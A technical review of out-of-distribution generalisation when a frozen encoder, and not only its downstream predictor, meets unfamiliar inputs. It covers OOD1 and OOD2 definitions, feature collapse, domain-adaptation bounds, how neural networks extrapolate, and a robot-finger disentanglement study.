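# Out-of-distribution generalisation when the encoder itself receives unfamiliar inputs

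## What it means for the encoder, or only the predictor, to be out of distribution

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the ability of a trained model to give correct outputs on inputs from a different distribution than its training data. For example, a classifier trained on daytime photographs may have to classify photographs taken at night. Inputs from the training distribution are in distribution (ID). Whether an input is ID or OOD therefore depends on the training set, and many machine-learning systems have two parts trained on different sets. An input can then be OOD for one part and ID for the other.

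The encoder $e$ turns a raw input $x$, such as an image, into a shorter vector $e(x)$, called a representation or code. The downstream predictor $h$ takes the code and produces the answer, so the whole system computes $h(e(x))$. The predictor can be a classifier, a regression model or a policy that picks a robot's next movement. Because labelled examples are costly, engineers usually train the encoder once, on a large pool of data with few or no labels, and reuse it for many tasks. They often keep the encoder frozen, with its parameters fixed, while they train the predictor. The predictor receives only the code, so it cannot use the original input to correct errors in the code.

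Much of the research uses synthetic images, because their makers control every property. Factors of variation are the properties that can vary when an image is generated, such as an object's colour, position or shape. A researcher with labels for these factors can hold out one colour from training, leave everything else alone, and check whether the code still contains the object's position.

Most encoders in the early experiments come from variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE pairs the encoder with a decoder, which maps a code back to an image. For each image the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every dimension of the code $z$, the decoder reconstructs the image from a sample of that distribution, and training maximises

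$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

The expectation is high when the reconstruction is accurate. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the encoder's distribution over codes, $q(z|x)$, is from a fixed bell curve $p(z)$, and penalising it limits how much information about the image the code can hold. A standard VAE has $\beta = 1$, while in a β-VAE the experimenter chooses the value. A large β can make the code lose factors that affect few pixels. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (Dittadi, 2022) describes some models with $\beta = 4$ that reconstructed a cube as a cylinder of the right colour in the right place, because the code had lost the cube's rotation.

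Larger values of β also tend to encourage disentanglement, though how much depends on the dataset. In a disentangled representation, separate dimensions (or groups of dimensions) encode separate factors. *DARLA* (Higgins, Pal and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the benefit with an agent that should pick up oranges and avoid apples. In training, the oranges are in blue rooms and the apples in red ones. If the representation blends fruit and room, the agent may learn a rule that applies only to oranges in blue rooms, which fails when the rooms are swapped. If fruit and room occupy separate dimensions, the policy can ignore the room. Unlabelled images alone do not reliably produce disentangled representations, but *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) obtained them by training on pairs of images that share some factors.

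Locatello and colleagues also tested whether these codes help under a shift, such as predicting an object's shape when every labelled training image shows a red object and no test image does. They fixed one randomly chosen factor at a single value, trained a tree-based classifier on the codes of 10,000 such images, and tested it on images with other values of that factor. Accuracy was lower than on an ordinary test split, but the two ranges overlapped a good deal, and both were clearly better than guessing from class frequencies. So the classifier generalised fairly well to values missing from its training set. But the encoder's training images were drawn from the entire dataset, so this test cannot show whether an encoder fails on new inputs.

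Earlier work by Higgins and colleagues tested both cases. They trained an encoder, froze it, trained a policy on top and then changed the environment. In their video-game test, the encoder's training data included every object in every room, so the test's pairing of object and room was new only to the policy. In their robot-arm tests, the object colours or the real camera images were new to the encoder as well. They called the game test interpolation because the individual factor values were familiar, and the test with new colours extrapolation because some values were new. They did not measure how much of the error came from the encoder and how much from the policy.

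### The definition of OOD1 and OOD2

Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, gave the two situations names. Their set-up has three datasets:

- $D$ trains the encoder.
- $D_1$, a subset of $D$, trains the predictor, which learns to read the values of the factors from the codes.
- $D_2$ is the test set, and its distribution differs from that of $D_1$.

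In OOD1, $D_2$ is also a subset of $D$. In OOD2, $D_2$ and $D$ are disjoint and have different distributions.

Suppose every image in $D$ shows a red or a blue object, and every image in $D_1$ shows a red one. If the test images show blue objects, this is OOD1, because blue is new to the predictor but not to the encoder. If the test objects are neither red nor blue, this is OOD2, because their colour is new to both. The error measure of Dittadi and colleagues leaves out the factor that shifted, here colour, so it measures whether a new colour makes the predictor less accurate on the other factors, such as the object's position.

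Because $D_1$ lies inside $D$, an image from outside $D$ is new to the predictor too, so the encoder is never the only part out of distribution. Under OOD1 the codes should be accurate, so a large error suggests a fault in the predictor. Under OOD2 the encoder, like other neural networks, may handle unfamiliar images badly and produce inaccurate codes, so a large error could come from either the encoder or the predictor.

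### Familiar and unfamiliar codes

The definition classifies test sets by their images, but the predictor receives only codes, and the encoder may map a new image to a familiar code. It therefore helps to ask separately whether the images are out of distribution for the encoder and whether the codes are out of distribution for the predictor.

| | Code resembles those on which the predictor trained | Code lies outside them |
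|---|---|---|
| **Encoder's training data covered such inputs** | The ordinary test case. Also OOD1 when the code omits the factor that changed | Typical OOD1: the code is accurate, but the predictor must extrapolate |
| **Input is new to the encoder** | OOD2: harmless if the code is right about what the task needs, deceptive if it is wrong | OOD2: the code may be wrong, and the predictor has no training in that region |

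How the blue object affects the predictor depends on how the encoder represents colour. If colour has its own dimension, the object's code is unusual only in that dimension, and a predictor that uses only the position dimensions is unaffected. If the encoder discards colour, the object's code is familiar. If colour is mixed into every dimension, the whole code shifts, and the predictor has to extrapolate even though the encoder has encoded the object correctly.

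An unfamiliar code for an unfamiliar image hurts accuracy, but software can flag it by comparing it with the codes from training. This check fails when the encoder gives an unfamiliar image a familiar code. For example, suppose yellow is absent from $D$ and the encoder maps a yellow cube at 20 degrees to the code of an orange cube at 60 degrees. The predictor $h$ was trained on many codes like that one, so it predicts 60 degrees. A better predictor would not help, because $h$ must give the same output for any two images with the same code, and that output cannot be right for both when their rotations differ.

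Something close to this happens in practice. Dittadi shows VAE reconstructions in which cubes of unseen colours come out in colours from the training set, very often with the wrong rotation. Reconstructions are indirect evidence, though, because a decoder that has learned to draw only eight colours will draw one of them whatever the code contains. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) points out that the picture also depends on the decoder, and that we should examine the encoder's output instead.

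Work on uncertainty estimation, where the problem goes by the name of feature collapse, looks at the codes directly. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, trained classifiers on handwritten digits, fitted a Gaussian density to the internal features of each class, and then fed in pictures of clothing. In two older architectures, LeNet and VGG-16, the densities for clothing overlapped with those for digits, so the features alone could not reveal that a shirt is not a digit. In a residual network with spectral normalisation, a constraint on the network's weights, the two separated. The constraint is meant to keep distances between features roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

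$$K_L \, d_I(x_1,x_2) \le d_F(f(x_1),f(x_2)) \le K_U \, d_I(x_1,x_2).$$

Here $d_I$ and $d_F$ are distances between inputs and between features, $f$ is the feature extractor, and $K_L$ and $K_U$ are constants. The lower bound rules out collapse, since two distant inputs cannot share a code. This makes an unfamiliar input easier to detect but does not make its code correct, so the input moves one column to the right in the table and stays in the bottom row.

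*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) gives an information-theoretic reason why training would produce such collapse. Its theorem splits an input into independent domain features $x_d$ and class features $x_y$, and assumes that all training data come from a single domain. A representation $z$ that keeps only what the labels require then satisfies $I(x_d; z) = 0$, meaning that it carries no information about the domain features. For example, if every training image shows a skin lesion, nothing in training rewards a representation that records the presence of skin. Real networks only approximate this optimum, so the theorem explains a tendency but does not predict where a given encoder will map a given image from another domain.

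A familiar code for an unfamiliar input can also be desirable. If the encoder gives a yellow cube rotated by 20 degrees the code of an orange cube at the same angle, a predictor of rotation will be right. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (2018) proposes translating a strange input into a familiar one that calls for the same action, such as steering a car the same way. A perfect match would solve the problem, but some inputs have no meaningful counterpart in the training data, and acting on a single wrong guess could be catastrophic. The paper therefore proposes keeping a distribution over possible matches, which should be broad for a truly strange input and so make a risk-averse controller more cautious.

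### What the definition leaves open

The original OOD1 test uses only images the encoder was trained on, because $D_2$ lies inside $D$. It therefore hides any drop in the encoder's performance on new images from the same distribution. Read literally, the definitions also leave out a new image of a blue object, which is not OOD1 because it is not in $D$, and not OOD2 because it does not differ in distribution. Later work uses the term OOD1 more loosely. Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, trained robot policies on frozen encoders and counted any cube colour in the encoder's training data as OOD1, even though the simulator renders new frames as the robot moves. This is closer to how people would use such a system, but it makes an OOD1 failure slightly less clear evidence of a fault in the predictor.

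Test inputs can also be "disjoint" from the training data to different degrees. Träuble and colleagues classify a cube of an unseen colour, a sphere in place of the cube, and camera images of the real robot all as OOD2. Even a red cube on the real robot counts, although the simulated training data included red cubes, because a photograph differs from a rendering in many other ways. Dittadi notes that the step from simulation to reality cannot be precisely described in terms of the dataset's factors. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) offers a rough scale, from new combinations of known features, through inputs with new stylistic features, to inputs that may share nothing with the training data. An OOD2 score is hard to interpret without knowing where the test falls on such a scale.

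The mildest grade on that scale is the hardest to classify. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, consider an encoder whose training images show penguins only in snow, and then a penguin in the desert. They describe a scene by $K$ groups of latent variables, one group per concept. If $\mathcal{Z}_{\mathrm{ID}}$ is the set of combinations in the training data and $\mathcal{Z}_k$ the set of values that concept $k$ takes there, the out-of-domain set is

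$$\mathcal{Z}_{\mathrm{OOD}} = (\mathcal{Z}_1 \times \dots \times \mathcal{Z}_K) \setminus \mathcal{Z}_{\mathrm{ID}}.$$

Each scene in this set combines familiar factor values in a new way. The scene therefore counts as new to the encoder, and a test on it belongs under OOD2.

Not every missing combination of factors is a distribution shift. The robot images of Dittadi and colleagues cover fewer than one in a thousand of the possible combinations, yet a random new one is still in distribution because the gaps are scattered at random. The penguin in the desert is different because a whole region of combinations is missing from the training data. Studies disagree on how well encoders handle such a region. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data*, found that images with unseen pairings of object size and viewing angle were encoded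 in sensible places among the existing codes, while *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* reports mostly poor results when a classifier has to recognise new combinations from the code. Researchers can list what is missing from these small datasets, but this is much harder for an encoder trained on a large part of the web.

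## Theory: why training leaves an encoder undetermined on unseen inputs

Training changes an encoder only through a loss, and the loss depends only on the codes of the training inputs. Suppose two encoders give the same code to every input that the training distribution can produce, but different codes to some inputs outside it. Their losses are equal, so the training data gives no basis for choosing between them, even if only one encodes the new inputs correctly. More data from the same distribution would not help, because the two encoders agree on that data as well.

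*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) illustrates the problem by comparing $\sin x$ with its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial. The two differ by at most 0.008 between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, so a modest number of noisy samples from that window are not enough to tell which function produced them. At $x = 2\pi$, however, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. The paper shows more generally that, for any finite training window, infinitely many processes agree on the window to within any chosen tolerance and disagree arbitrarily outside it.

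An identifiability theorem for disentanglement gives assumptions under which every encoder with the lowest possible loss recovers the true factors of variation, up to harmless changes such as their order. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) points out that these guarantees hold only for the training distribution, and only with infinite data. The paper describes an image as $x = g(y)$, where $y$ lists the factor values and $g$ is the rendering process. A perfect encoder would compute $g^{-1}$ for every image, but training constrains the encoder only on images whose factor values occur in the training data. An encoder trained only on small and medium-sized objects can therefore measure those exactly and still give a large one the wrong size.

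### A linear example

Suppose a linear encoder $z = a x_1 + w x_2$ should output $x_1$. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ could represent an object's position and colour, respectively. In the training data, $x_1$ has mean 0 and variance 1, while $x_2$ is always 0. Training sets $a$ to 1, giving $z = x_1 + w x_2$. It leaves $w$ undetermined because $w$ always multiplies zero, so every value of $w$ gives a training error of zero.

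At test time $x_2$ starts to vary, which makes this a case of OOD2. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The old predictor simply outputs $z$, as it did in training, so its expected squared error is $\mathbb{E}[(w x_2)^2] = w^2$. Now suppose we collect labels from the test distribution and train a new linear predictor $cz$ on the same codes. Its error is

$$\mathbb{E}[(x_1 - cz)^2] = (1-c)^2 + c^2 w^2,$$

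which is lowest at $c = 1/(1+w^2)$, where it equals $w^2/(1+w^2)$. For $w = 1$, retraining lowers the error from 1 to 0.5. For $w = 0.5$, it lowers the error only from 0.25 to 0.2.

The remaining error comes from the encoder, which gives different inputs the same code, as with the yellow and orange cubes. With $w = 1$, the code $z = 1$ could come from $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, or from $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$. If the inputs are normally distributed, even a nonlinear predictor cannot reduce the error below $w^2/(1+w^2)$. But if each input is either $+1$ or $-1$ and $w = 0.5$, the sign of $z$ always equals $x_1$, so a nonlinear predictor makes no errors.

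Under OOD1 the encoder is right. For example, it might output $z = x_1$ everywhere, while the predictor was trained only on values of $x_1$ up to 1 and learned a function that levels off there. At $x_1 = 2$ the predictor outputs 1, a squared error of 1. Retraining it with a few labelled examples near $x_1 = 2$ removes this error, because the code already contains the answer. The OOD1 error can be larger than the OOD2 error, which is only 0.01 when $w = 0.1$. The two cases differ in whether retraining the predictor can remove the error.

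What fixes $w$ in practice? Each step of gradient descent changes $w$ by an amount proportional to $x_2$, which is always 0, so $w$ keeps its random starting value. This changes if we add independent noise of variance 0.01 to both inputs during training and still ask for the clean $x_1$. The expected loss becomes

$$(1-a)^2 + 0.01\,a^2 + 0.01\,w^2,$$

which has a single minimum, at $w = 0$ and $a = 1/1.01 \approx 0.99$. On clean test inputs the squared error is then about 0.0001. The noise makes the second input vary in a way that has nothing to do with $x_1$, so any weight on it costs accuracy. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would add the same kind of terms to the loss and have the same effect.

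But noise leads to $w = 0$ whether or not zero is correct. If the task were to output $x_1 + x_2$, the training data would be the same, since $x_2$ is always 0 in it. The encoder would again learn to ignore $x_2$, and its test error would be about 1. So noise helps only if the inputs that never varied in training are irrelevant to the task. That is often a reasonable assumption, and Dittadi and colleagues found that input noise helped real image encoders under OOD2.

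### The domain-adaptation bound

One might hope to catch a bad encoder by comparing its codes for old and new inputs. The theory of domain adaptation deals with this comparison. An engineer has labelled examples from a source domain, such as financial news, but only unlabelled examples from a target domain, such as medical abstracts. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound on the target error of a predictor $h$ that receives codes from a fixed encoder. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the sample grows, it is

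$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + d(S,T) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h'}\,[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')].$$

Here $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are error rates on the source and target domains, and $d(S,T)$ is a divergence between the two sets of codes. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that any single predictor achieves on both domains.

The bound follows from comparing $h$ with that best joint predictor, $h^*$. On the target domain, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most $d$ higher on the target domain than on the source domain. Later versions of the theorem define $d$ as the largest such difference for any two predictors. On the source domain, $h$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the right-hand side.

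Unlabelled data are enough to estimate $d$. Ben-David and colleagues trained a classifier to tell source codes from target codes. If its error rate is $r$, the estimate is $2(1-2r)$, which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right. They then compared three representations for a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, training it on 100 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and testing it on biomedical abstracts. The first representation kept the original features, about three million. The second projected these at random onto 200 dimensions. The third, structural correspondence learning, also used 200 dimensions, but chose them by how each feature co-occurs with features that are frequent in both domains.

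| Representation | Training loss on source | Estimated divergence | Error on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

Divergence alone was a poor guide to error here. The random projection made the two domains hard to tell apart but had by far the highest error. The original features came within four percentage points of the best result despite having nearly the maximum divergence. The random projection's high training loss was at least a warning sign.

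No such warning exists for $\lambda$, because its definition contains the target error, which nobody can measure without target labels. Ben-David and colleagues assume that $\lambda$ is small for any reasonable representation. They acknowledge that one can construct exceptions but believe these do not occur in realistic problems with a rich enough class of predictors. However, $\lambda$ depends on the encoder. In the linear example, with squared error in place of error rates, a predictor that receives the raw inputs can output $x_1$ and be right on both domains, so $\lambda = 0$. For a linear predictor that receives only $z$, $\lambda$ is $2w^2/(2+w^2)$, or two thirds when $w = 1$.

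### How matching codes can hide a failure

Many adaptation methods train the encoder to make the first two terms of the bound small, by finding codes that give a low source error and have the same distribution in both domains. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) constructed a case in which an encoder achieves both perfectly but fails completely on the target domain.

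Their source inputs are uniform between $-1$ and 0, with label 1 above $-1/2$. Their target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below $3/2$. Answering 1 between $-1/2$ and $3/2$, and 0 elsewhere, is correct for every raw input in both domains. An encoder that adds 1 to every negative input and subtracts 1 from every positive one makes both sets of codes uniform between 0 and 1, so the divergence is zero. But the source input $-0.3$ and the target input 1.7 then share the code 0.7, although their labels are 1 and 0. The same conflict occurs at every code, so a predictor that is always right on the source domain is always wrong on the target domain. Any predictor's two error rates add up to 1, so $\lambda$ has risen from 0 to 1.

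Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, independently reached a similar conclusion, with an example in which the data cannot distinguish a good encoder from a bad one. The inputs are points in a square centred on the origin, and the label is 1 when $x_2$ is positive. Source points lie only in the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and target points only in the other two. One encoder keeps only $x_1$, and another keeps only $x_2$. With either encoder, source and target codes have the same distribution, and a threshold predicts the source labels perfectly, because in the source data $x_2$ is positive exactly when $x_1$ is negative. On the target domain, the threshold on $x_2$ still makes no errors, but the threshold on $x_1$ gets every label wrong.

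Matching codes can even force errors when the labels occur in different proportions. Suppose half of the source examples are positive but nine in ten of the target examples are. If the codes have the same distribution in both domains, any predictor must give a positive answer equally often in both. Its two error rates must then add up to at least 0.4. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound that also covers codes that match only partly:

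$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Z_S, Z_T)\right)^2.$$

The Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$ measures how much two distributions differ. One term applies it to the distributions of the labels $Y$, and the other to those of the codes $Z$. The inequality applies when the label distributions differ at least as much as the code distributions. It is loose, giving only 0.07 in the example just described, but it holds for every algorithm. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from it that methods of this type are "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ.

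Both groups also tested a domain-adversarial network, which trains its encoder so that a second network cannot distinguish source codes from target codes. Zhao and colleagues used three sets of digit images in which the digits occur in different proportions. Accuracy on the target set rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. As Johansson and colleagues removed more digits from the target set, the network's target error grew steadily. But when they kept its encoder and refitted the predictor with target labels, accuracy was almost as high as for a model trained fully on target labels. So in this experiment, unlike the constructed examples, the codes still contained most of the information about the digit.

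Johansson and colleagues propose a different bound, with three terms. The first is the source error, reweighted so that the source codes resemble the target codes. The second grows with the share of target codes in regions where source codes are rare. This second term does not require the two distributions to be equal, so a target set with fewer digits does not increase it. The third is the extra target error from information the encoder discards. It cannot be measured without target labels, but it is zero if the encoder is invertible, meaning that no two inputs share a code. They conjecture that it stays small for nearly invertible encoders, which would justify training an encoder to reconstruct its inputs.

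That remedy is weaker under OOD2. In domain adaptation, the encoder can train on unlabelled target inputs. Under OOD2 it has none, and reconstructing its training images accurately does not make it invertible on other images. Brady and colleagues address this gap by inverting a decoder. Matching codes is harder for the same reason. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021) tests methods that match codes across several training domains on an unseen domain. On handwritten digits with misleading colours, most methods matched codes only on the training domains. On tissue images from several hospitals, codes became more alike across all domains, but those from the unseen domain became less useful for classification.

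### How trained networks extrapolate

The loss may leave the encoder undetermined, but training still produces one particular encoder, and we can infer a good deal from its architecture about what it does with unfamiliar inputs. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0, u)$ for an input $u$. Such a network computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces, the outermost of which extend forever. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) fits small ReLU networks to $x^2$ between $-3$ and 3. More training points improve where the pieces join inside that range, but do not constrain the function outside it. A network that leaves the range at $x = 3$ with the correct slope of 6 will output 51 at $x = 10$ instead of 100.

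Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that the linear behaviour starts soon after inputs leave the training range. Their theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. Training is then equivalent to kernel regression, which is much easier to analyse. Along any direction $v$ from the origin, the slope of the network's output approaches a constant $\beta_v$, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ at distance $t$. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line fitted the predictions outside the training range with $R^2$ above 0.99. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

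The networks can extrapolate linear functions, but only if the training data cover every direction from the origin. The linear example above violates this condition because its data lie on a single line. Xu and colleagues tested this by holding one input constant during training, and the networks extrapolated a linear function much worse than when the data covered all directions. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, adds an exception to the theorem, in which the extrapolation is quadratic when the unfamiliar point lies close to the origin.

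Adding layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard mean and variance, changes how a network extrapolates. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that for infinitely wide networks without it, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. With one such layer anywhere in the network, the expected output stays bounded for every input. Their tests on small ReLU networks were consistent with this, as plain networks continued the trend at the edge of the data while normalised ones soon levelled off. Levelling off is safer for a robot arm that would otherwise receive an extreme voltage, but it is less accurate if, for example, the true function is a straight line.

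With images, a network's outputs often level off as inputs become less familiar, even without a theorem that requires it. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks and transformers on eight datasets and tested them on shifted inputs, such as sketches in place of photographs. They measured the size of each shift by training a small classifier to tell the test data from the training data. The larger the shift, the closer the predictions came to a constant, which was usually near the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, that prediction is the frequency of each label in the training set.

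Kang and colleagues traced this to the network's later layers. Features of training images lie mostly in the few directions that the weight matrices amplify. Features of unfamiliar images lie partly outside these directions, so they shrink from layer to layer until the output depends mainly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds. With the features set to zero, the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant answer. The tendency has exceptions, including adversarial images, which an attacker has altered to cause errors. Kang and colleagues do not yet know which properties of a shift determine how reliable the tendency is.

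The results of Kang and colleagues are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues because the two studies move away from the training data in different ways. Xu and colleagues scale inputs up without limit along a fixed direction. Kang and colleagues rotate images, add noise or change their style, so their inputs differ from the training data more in direction than in size. A ReLU network without biases doubles its output when its input doubles, but it can still respond weakly to a direction absent from training.

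In an encoder, growth produces extreme codes, far from those the predictor trained on. Drift towards a constant can give many different new images nearly the same code, which is a form of feature collapse. Idnani, Madan and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t forget the nullspace!*, describe a related failure in classifiers, in which test data from a new domain lie in the nullspace of the learned features, the directions that the features ignore. In the linear example, noise puts $x_2$ in the nullspace by setting $w$ to 0, which makes the encoder fail only if the task needs $x_2$.

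### Limits of the argument

The underdetermination argument proves that some encoder with a perfect training loss fails on new inputs, but not that training will find one. Ziomek and colleagues show that some networks with layer normalisation reach the lowest possible loss and still have arbitrarily large outputs far from the data. Their guarantee of bounded outputs holds only for networks trained by gradient descent from a standard random initialisation. The initialisation and training procedure therefore rule out some encoders that the loss alone allows.

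The form of the input also affects extrapolation. In the sine example, *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* compares a network that receives $x$ with one that receives the pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$. Their training losses are indistinguishable, but the second network never has to extrapolate, because its inputs lie on the same circle however large $x$ becomes. This works because the pair builds in the correct assumption that the function repeats. If the data had come from the Taylor polynomial, the same choice would have guaranteed a wrong answer. *Into the danger zone* (2026) examines more generally which assumptions about the true function make stable extrapolation possible, and derives guarantees for very smooth (holomorphic) functions. It also notes that trained networks in scientific applications often generalise much further from their data than pessimistic guarantees suggest.

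Results on unfamiliar images are mixed. Johansson and colleagues cite a standard test in which a network learns from plain black-and-white digits and must then classify digits laid over colour photographs. None of these images resembles the training set, yet earlier studies reached over 55% accuracy without using any of them in training, compared with about 10% for guessing. With unlabelled images of this kind, accuracy rose above 80%, and with labelled ones above 95%. However, *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports that a network trained on handwritten digits did poorly on printed ones, even when the new images were close to the training data.

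OOD1 can also be hard, because the predictor is also learned and its training leaves its output undetermined on unfamiliar codes. Suppose an encoder outputs $x_1$ perfectly and a ReLU predictor has to square it. If the predictor is trained on values up to 3, it can again output 51 at $x_1 = 10$, where the correct answer is 100. Retraining can fix this, but it requires labelled examples from the new region, and a system already in use may have to act before they are available.

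## A controlled comparison of the two shifts on images of a robot finger

In theory, an encoder can fail on unfamiliar inputs and a predictor can fail on unfamiliar codes. To find out how often each happens in trained systems, Dittadi and colleagues (ICLR 2021) trained over a thousand encoders on images of a simulated robot and tested each under both OOD1 and OOD2.

### The images and the encoders

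The scene is a bowl-shaped stage with a coloured cube and a three-jointed robot finger. Seven factors determine each image: the three joint angles and the cube's two position coordinates, rotation and hue. The joint angles and coordinates each take 30 evenly spaced values, the rotation takes 10 between 0° and 81°, and the hue takes 12, one every 30° around the colour wheel. Some combinations are impossible because the finger would pass through the cube or the floor, so the factors are correlated, unlike in most earlier datasets of this kind. The finger can also hide much of the cube. About 1.52 billion combinations are possible, and the dataset contains a million of them. Dittadi and colleagues also took 1,809 photographs of the physical robot from the same viewpoint and recorded all seven factors for each.

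Encoders with four convolutional layers, which most researchers used for such work, never captured all seven factors. The cube's rotation and the lowest joint were the hardest to capture, because they change few pixels and so barely affect the reconstruction error. An encoder with 23 convolutional layers usually captured all seven. The team used it to train 1,080 β-VAEs, ten for each of the 108 combinations of three values of β (1, 2 and 4), three code lengths (10, 25 and 50), three schedules for phasing in the β penalty, training with or without weak supervision, and training with or without noise on the input images.

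The weakly supervised models trained on 500,000 pairs of images that differ in exactly one factor. For each pair, the method estimates which code dimensions the two images should share and averages them, which encourages each factor to occupy its own dimension. The study measured disentanglement partly with the DCI score, which reaches 1 when each code dimension is useful for predicting only one factor. Of the weakly supervised models, 29% scored above 0.99, while none of the unsupervised models learned a disentangled code.

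### The five tests

The encoders' training images contained only eight of the twelve hues. After freezing an encoder, the team trained one predictor per factor on its codes for 10,000 labelled images. They tried boosted trees, random forests and neural networks with one to three hidden layers. Random forests gave similar results to boosted trees, and the networks gave similar results to one another, so the paper reports only boosted trees and a network with two hidden layers. Each of the five tests used 5,000 simulated images, except OOD2-B, which used the photographs.

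| Test | Cubes in the predictor's training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| OOD1-A | Red only | The encoder's other seven hues |
| OOD1-B | The four hues with the highest angles on the colour wheel | The four with the lowest angles (extrapolation) |
| OOD1-C | Every second hue of the eight | The four hues in between (interpolation) |
| OOD2-A | All eight hues | Simulated cubes in the four hues that the encoder never saw |
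| OOD2-B | All eight hues | Photographs of the real robot |

To compare factors with different units, Dittadi and colleagues rescaled each factor's values to run from 0 to 1. The transfer score is the mean absolute error, averaged over the six factors other than hue:

$$\frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\hat{y}_{ij}-y_{ij}\right|.$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the true value of factor $j$ in test image $i$, $\hat{y}_{ij}$ is the prediction, and $n$ is the number of test images. Lower is better. For comparison, a model that always predicts the middle of the range has an error of about 0.26 on a factor with 30 equally common values.

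The score leaves out hue, so mistaking a yellow cube for an orange one does not by itself raise it. It penalises rotation errors somewhat too heavily. A cube of a single colour looks the same after a quarter turn, so 81° looks much like 0°, but the score treats them as opposite ends of the range.

### Results when only the predictor is out of distribution

In all three OOD1 tests, encoders with more disentangled codes had lower transfer scores. The link was strong for boosted trees and mild for neural networks. A tree splits the data on one code dimension at a time, so its thresholds for the cube's position stay correct for a new hue only if the code keeps position and hue separate. A network can combine dimensions in its first layer, so with enough data it can separate the factors itself. The networks' errors were reliably low when the code was almost perfectly disentangled and varied widely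 otherwise.

With highly disentangled encoders, the errors were also very low in absolute terms, except in one test, where the network seemed to overfit. The paper labels this test OOD1-C but describes it as the split of one colour against seven, which is OOD1-A. The description is probably right, because training on red cubes alone leaves the network's weights on the hue dimension almost unconstrained, like $w$ in the linear example. A tree is less vulnerable, since it gains little by splitting on a dimension that hardly varies.

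Among the weakly supervised models, those that reconstructed their training images better also tended to be more disentangled. An engineer therefore needs no factor labels to pick an encoder that should do well under OOD1. There is less reason to trust this method under OOD2, because two encoders with the same loss on familiar images can encode unfamiliar ones differently. *One Phase Is Enough* (2026) gives a recent example from robotics, where policies trained in simulation on frozen image encoders had to insert a peg. The best encoder led by a small margin in simulation but by a large one on the real robot.

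### Results on new colours and real photographs

The link between disentanglement and low error was weaker under OOD2. In OOD2-A it was still noticeable for boosted trees but absent for networks. In OOD2-B it was minor at best, even for trees. The paper's abstract calls disentanglement a good predictor of out-of-distribution performance, which is too broad a summary of these results. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) cites the study among several with mixed or limited evidence on this question.

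The earlier reconstructions, in which cubes of unseen colours came out in training colours and often with the wrong rotation, suggest why the link weakens. These errors occurred even with models that perfectly disentangled the training images. Disentanglement describes how an encoder encodes images like those it was trained on. Replacing a red cube with a blue-green one may change a single dimension of the code, while replacing it with a yellow one also changes the dimensions for rotation. A predictor that uses only the rotation dimensions will then be wrong, even if it ignores hue.

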